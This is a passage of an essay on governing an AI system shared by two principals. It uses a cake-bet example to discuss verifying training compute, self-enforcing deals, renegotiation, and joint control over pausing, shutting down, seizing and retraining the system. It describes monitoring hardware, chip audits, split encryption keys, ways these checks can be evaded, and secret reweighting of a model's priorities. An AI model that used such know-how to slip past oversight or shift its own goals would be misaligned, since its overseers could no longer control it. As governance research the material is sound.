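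If the system settles bets, one party can get a poor result without anyone having broken the deal. Bob might expect 27 points from the bet on the cake's colour and get nothing, even though the robot did what was agreed. To check this, he would need a record of what the robot observed and the forecasts both sides gave when they signed. He could then calculate what the weights should have been.

### Verifying computing and verifying goals

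The principals can also inspect how the developers train the system. Most research on this concerns agreements between states to limit or regulate AI, but many of the methods would also suit a shared project. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that each party accurately describes the computing it reports, and that nobody is doing significant computing in secret. For a shared system, the first check shows that the developers used the agreed code and data, and the second shows that neither side is building a rival system.

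They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three methods that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Belfield describes another technique, in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

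Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool AI resources can be verified today, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to see how the resources are used. They expect that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules for AI computing in data centres within a few years. One way would be to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides have inspected. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI weapons, because states are unwilling to reveal how their weapons work.

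But verifying the computing does not verify the system's goals. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on weights, and inspectors confirm that the developers used those weights, the agreed data and the approved code. Interference could still leave one party with much less than it was promised. Lu and Jiang's training runs would have passed such an inspection if the contract had specified only the method.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since a state can obey a limit on training or reach a required test score without achieving the rule's purpose. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even with secure hardware and access to the right model. Inspecting training can therefore support tests and records of results, but cannot replace them.

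Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence of a breach in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. This would suit Alice and Bob too, because ending a useful agreement after one suspicious month could harm both of them more than the suspected breach.

### Giving the loser a reason to stay

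A system can follow the agreement perfectly and still give one principal a reason to leave. In the original bet on the cake's colour, each principal is 90% sure of winning and expects 27 points. The bet works only if the loser upholds the contract, as Critch and Russell recognise.

Now suppose that either person can leave after seeing the colour but before the robot hands over the cake. If one leaves, they scramble for the cake, which is worth 10 to each on average. Whoever loses the bet would get nothing by staying, so they always leave. This makes the bet worth only 10 to each person, half as much as agreeing to cut the cake in half.

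A guaranteed minimum solves this problem. Once the robot has seen the colour, it tosses a coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or cut it in half. The winner expects 25 points and the loser 10, so neither gains by leaving. Before they know the colour, each expects

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

This is 3.5 points less than the full bet but 3.5 points more than an equal split. The agreement is *self-enforcing*, meaning the parties keep to it without anyone forcing them.

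The more each party could get by leaving, the less they can bet. If leaving is worth *m* points to each, with *m* between 0 and 20, the winner can get at most 30 − *m*/2, and each expects 27 − 0.35*m* beforehand. At *m* = 20, the only possible agreement is to cut the cake in half, and above 20 no agreement holds.

If the loser could leave after the coin had landed in the winner's favour, the guarantee would no longer work, because the loser would again be facing nothing. The robot should therefore toss the coin and hand over the cake in one step. If it can't, the parties need a division that leaves the loser with enough every time. If the robot can cut the cake unevenly, giving the winner 22 points and the loser 14, each party expects 21.2 points from the bet without a coin toss.

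Another solution is to penalize leaving. If each party gave an outsider a deposit worth 10 points and lost it by leaving, walking away would be worth nothing and the full bet would hold. But then the loser would end up with no cake, which may be unfair even if it is enforceable. Two powerful states might also struggle to find an outsider able to keep a deposit from them.

In an agreement that lasts for years, each principal has to expect at least as much from staying as from leaving throughout, not only on the day they sign. The system could stop shifting weight away from a principal when the utility that principal expects from staying falls to what it expects from leaving. Because this depends on the principal's own forecast, an overconfident principal may stay for a long time while losing influence. The losing principal in the 2018 experiment might have done so even if it had been free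 to leave.

### Renegotiation

A party that threatens to leave may only want better terms. Suppose the contract promises the full bet with no guaranteed minimum, and the cake is red. Bob threatens to leave, which would also reduce Alice to 10 points. Both would rather make a new deal, and because their positions are now symmetrical, under all four fairness rules they would cut the cake in half. If they foresee this from the start, the bet has no effect and each expects only 20 points.

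With a minimum of exactly 10, Bob gets the same whether he stays or leaves, so he loses nothing by threatening to leave. Raising the minimum to 11 would make him lose a point if he carried out the threat. The change makes renegotiation less likely and lowers the points each party expects at the start by only 0.35, to 23.15.

Penalties have a similar weakness if the parties can cancel them. Suppose the contract requires the robot to erase itself if either party breaks the rules. After a breach, both might prefer to keep the robot. If they know this in advance, the penalty won't deter either of them. A deposit that goes to a third party after a breach is more credible, because the third party has no reason to return it.

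Some renegotiation is unavoidable. Suppose Alice and Bob have an agreement worth 22.5 to her and 15 to him, and two years later Alice's own robot has improved and is worth 24 to her. She will leave unless Bob accepts terms worth at least 24 to her, which leave him with at most 12. He should accept, because he gets nothing without her. A contract could forbid her from improving her own robot, but then Bob would need a way to detect a secret project. The parties could instead specify in advance how the terms will change when an alternative improves, although this may encourage both to spend more on alternatives.

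Renegotiation can also benefit both parties, for example when the system learns to do something new. They could set regular dates for reviewing the contract and keep the existing policy unless both agree to change it. This arrangement protects each side from sudden demands, but it lets whoever does best under the existing policy block improvements or insist on large concessions in return for accepting them.

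### Who can stop, take or retrain the system

Who controls the system affects what each party could get by leaving the agreement, and therefore which agreements will last. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends building artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a project that leaves no single country in control of superintelligence, to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. It also argues that being able to pause development for even a few months could be extremely valuable. These aims can conflict because sharing control may make pausing harder.

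If either party can shut down the system alone, the loser of a bet can threaten to do so to win concessions. If shutdown requires both parties' consent, a party that benefits from a fault can keep the faulty system running. Harack and colleagues describe the same dilemma for international emergency powers. A rival could use a shutdown mechanism to gain an advantage in war or industry, but if a few states can veto its use, it may almost never be used. They compare this to the UN Security Council, which rarely acts because its permanent members have vetoes.

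Alice and Bob could set different rules for different actions. Either of them could pause the system for two days, perhaps no more than twice a year, while an inspector investigates. A longer shutdown would need consent from both of them or from an agreed arbitrator, and any change to the system's goals would need consent from both. They would have to choose the length of the pause carefully, since even two days could be too long for a system that defends computer networks.

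They could enforce such rules with *joint control keys*, secret codes that the hardware requires from both parties before it will carry out certain commands. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that block forbidden work. To prevent abuse, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a weaker arrangement in which one side can see what the other authorises but cannot block it. This removes the risk of a hostile shutdown, but a party that sees a violation must respond in some other way.

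The location of the hardware matters just as much. Harack and colleagues warn that a party leaving an agreement may be able to seize whatever is on its territory. Suppose the robot's hardware is in Alice's house, so that leaving is worth 22 points to her and nothing to Bob. If the cake is red, she can have all of it. If it is green, she still needs at least 22 points to stay, which leaves Bob at most 16. Under their original beliefs, she now expects 29.2 points from the bet and he expects 14.4, instead of 27 each. Cutting the cake in half would not protect him either, because she would leave.

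Bob should therefore settle where the hardware will be before he discusses how to divide the cake. The parties could put the hardware in a neutral country or split it so that neither part is useful alone. Harack and colleagues point out that pooling resources can itself strengthen commitment, because a state may struggle to return them to its own projects.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for joint projects. A member leaving CERN cannot take the particle accelerator, but an engineer might be able to copy an AI model onto a few disks. The parties could encrypt the model and divide the key between them, so that neither could run a stolen copy alone. If each is to have a copy when the agreement ends, they need to specify this in the contract, and both should count that copy as part of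 what they would get by leaving.

Retraining may be the most important power to share, because whoever controls it can replace the agreed policy without changing the contract. Some methods allow a system's priorities to be changed without retraining. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies how to train one language model that follows whatever weights its user assigns to different priorities. Such a model would make it easier to carry out a renegotiated agreement, but also easier for one party to change the weights secretly. The parties would need to control the weights jointly and record every change.

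The system could also help protect the agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A shared system designed this way could refuse to help one owner retrain it without the other's consent. This would be a useful extra safeguard, but the hardware should still require both keys.

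The system will also need routine updates, and even an update meant to fix a security flaw could shift the balance between the principals. Alice and Bob should repeat their agreed tests and their secret ones after each update, and return to the last version they both approved if any test shows a change. That version may still have the flaw the update was meant to fix, so they need to decide in advance how long it can keep running while they argue.
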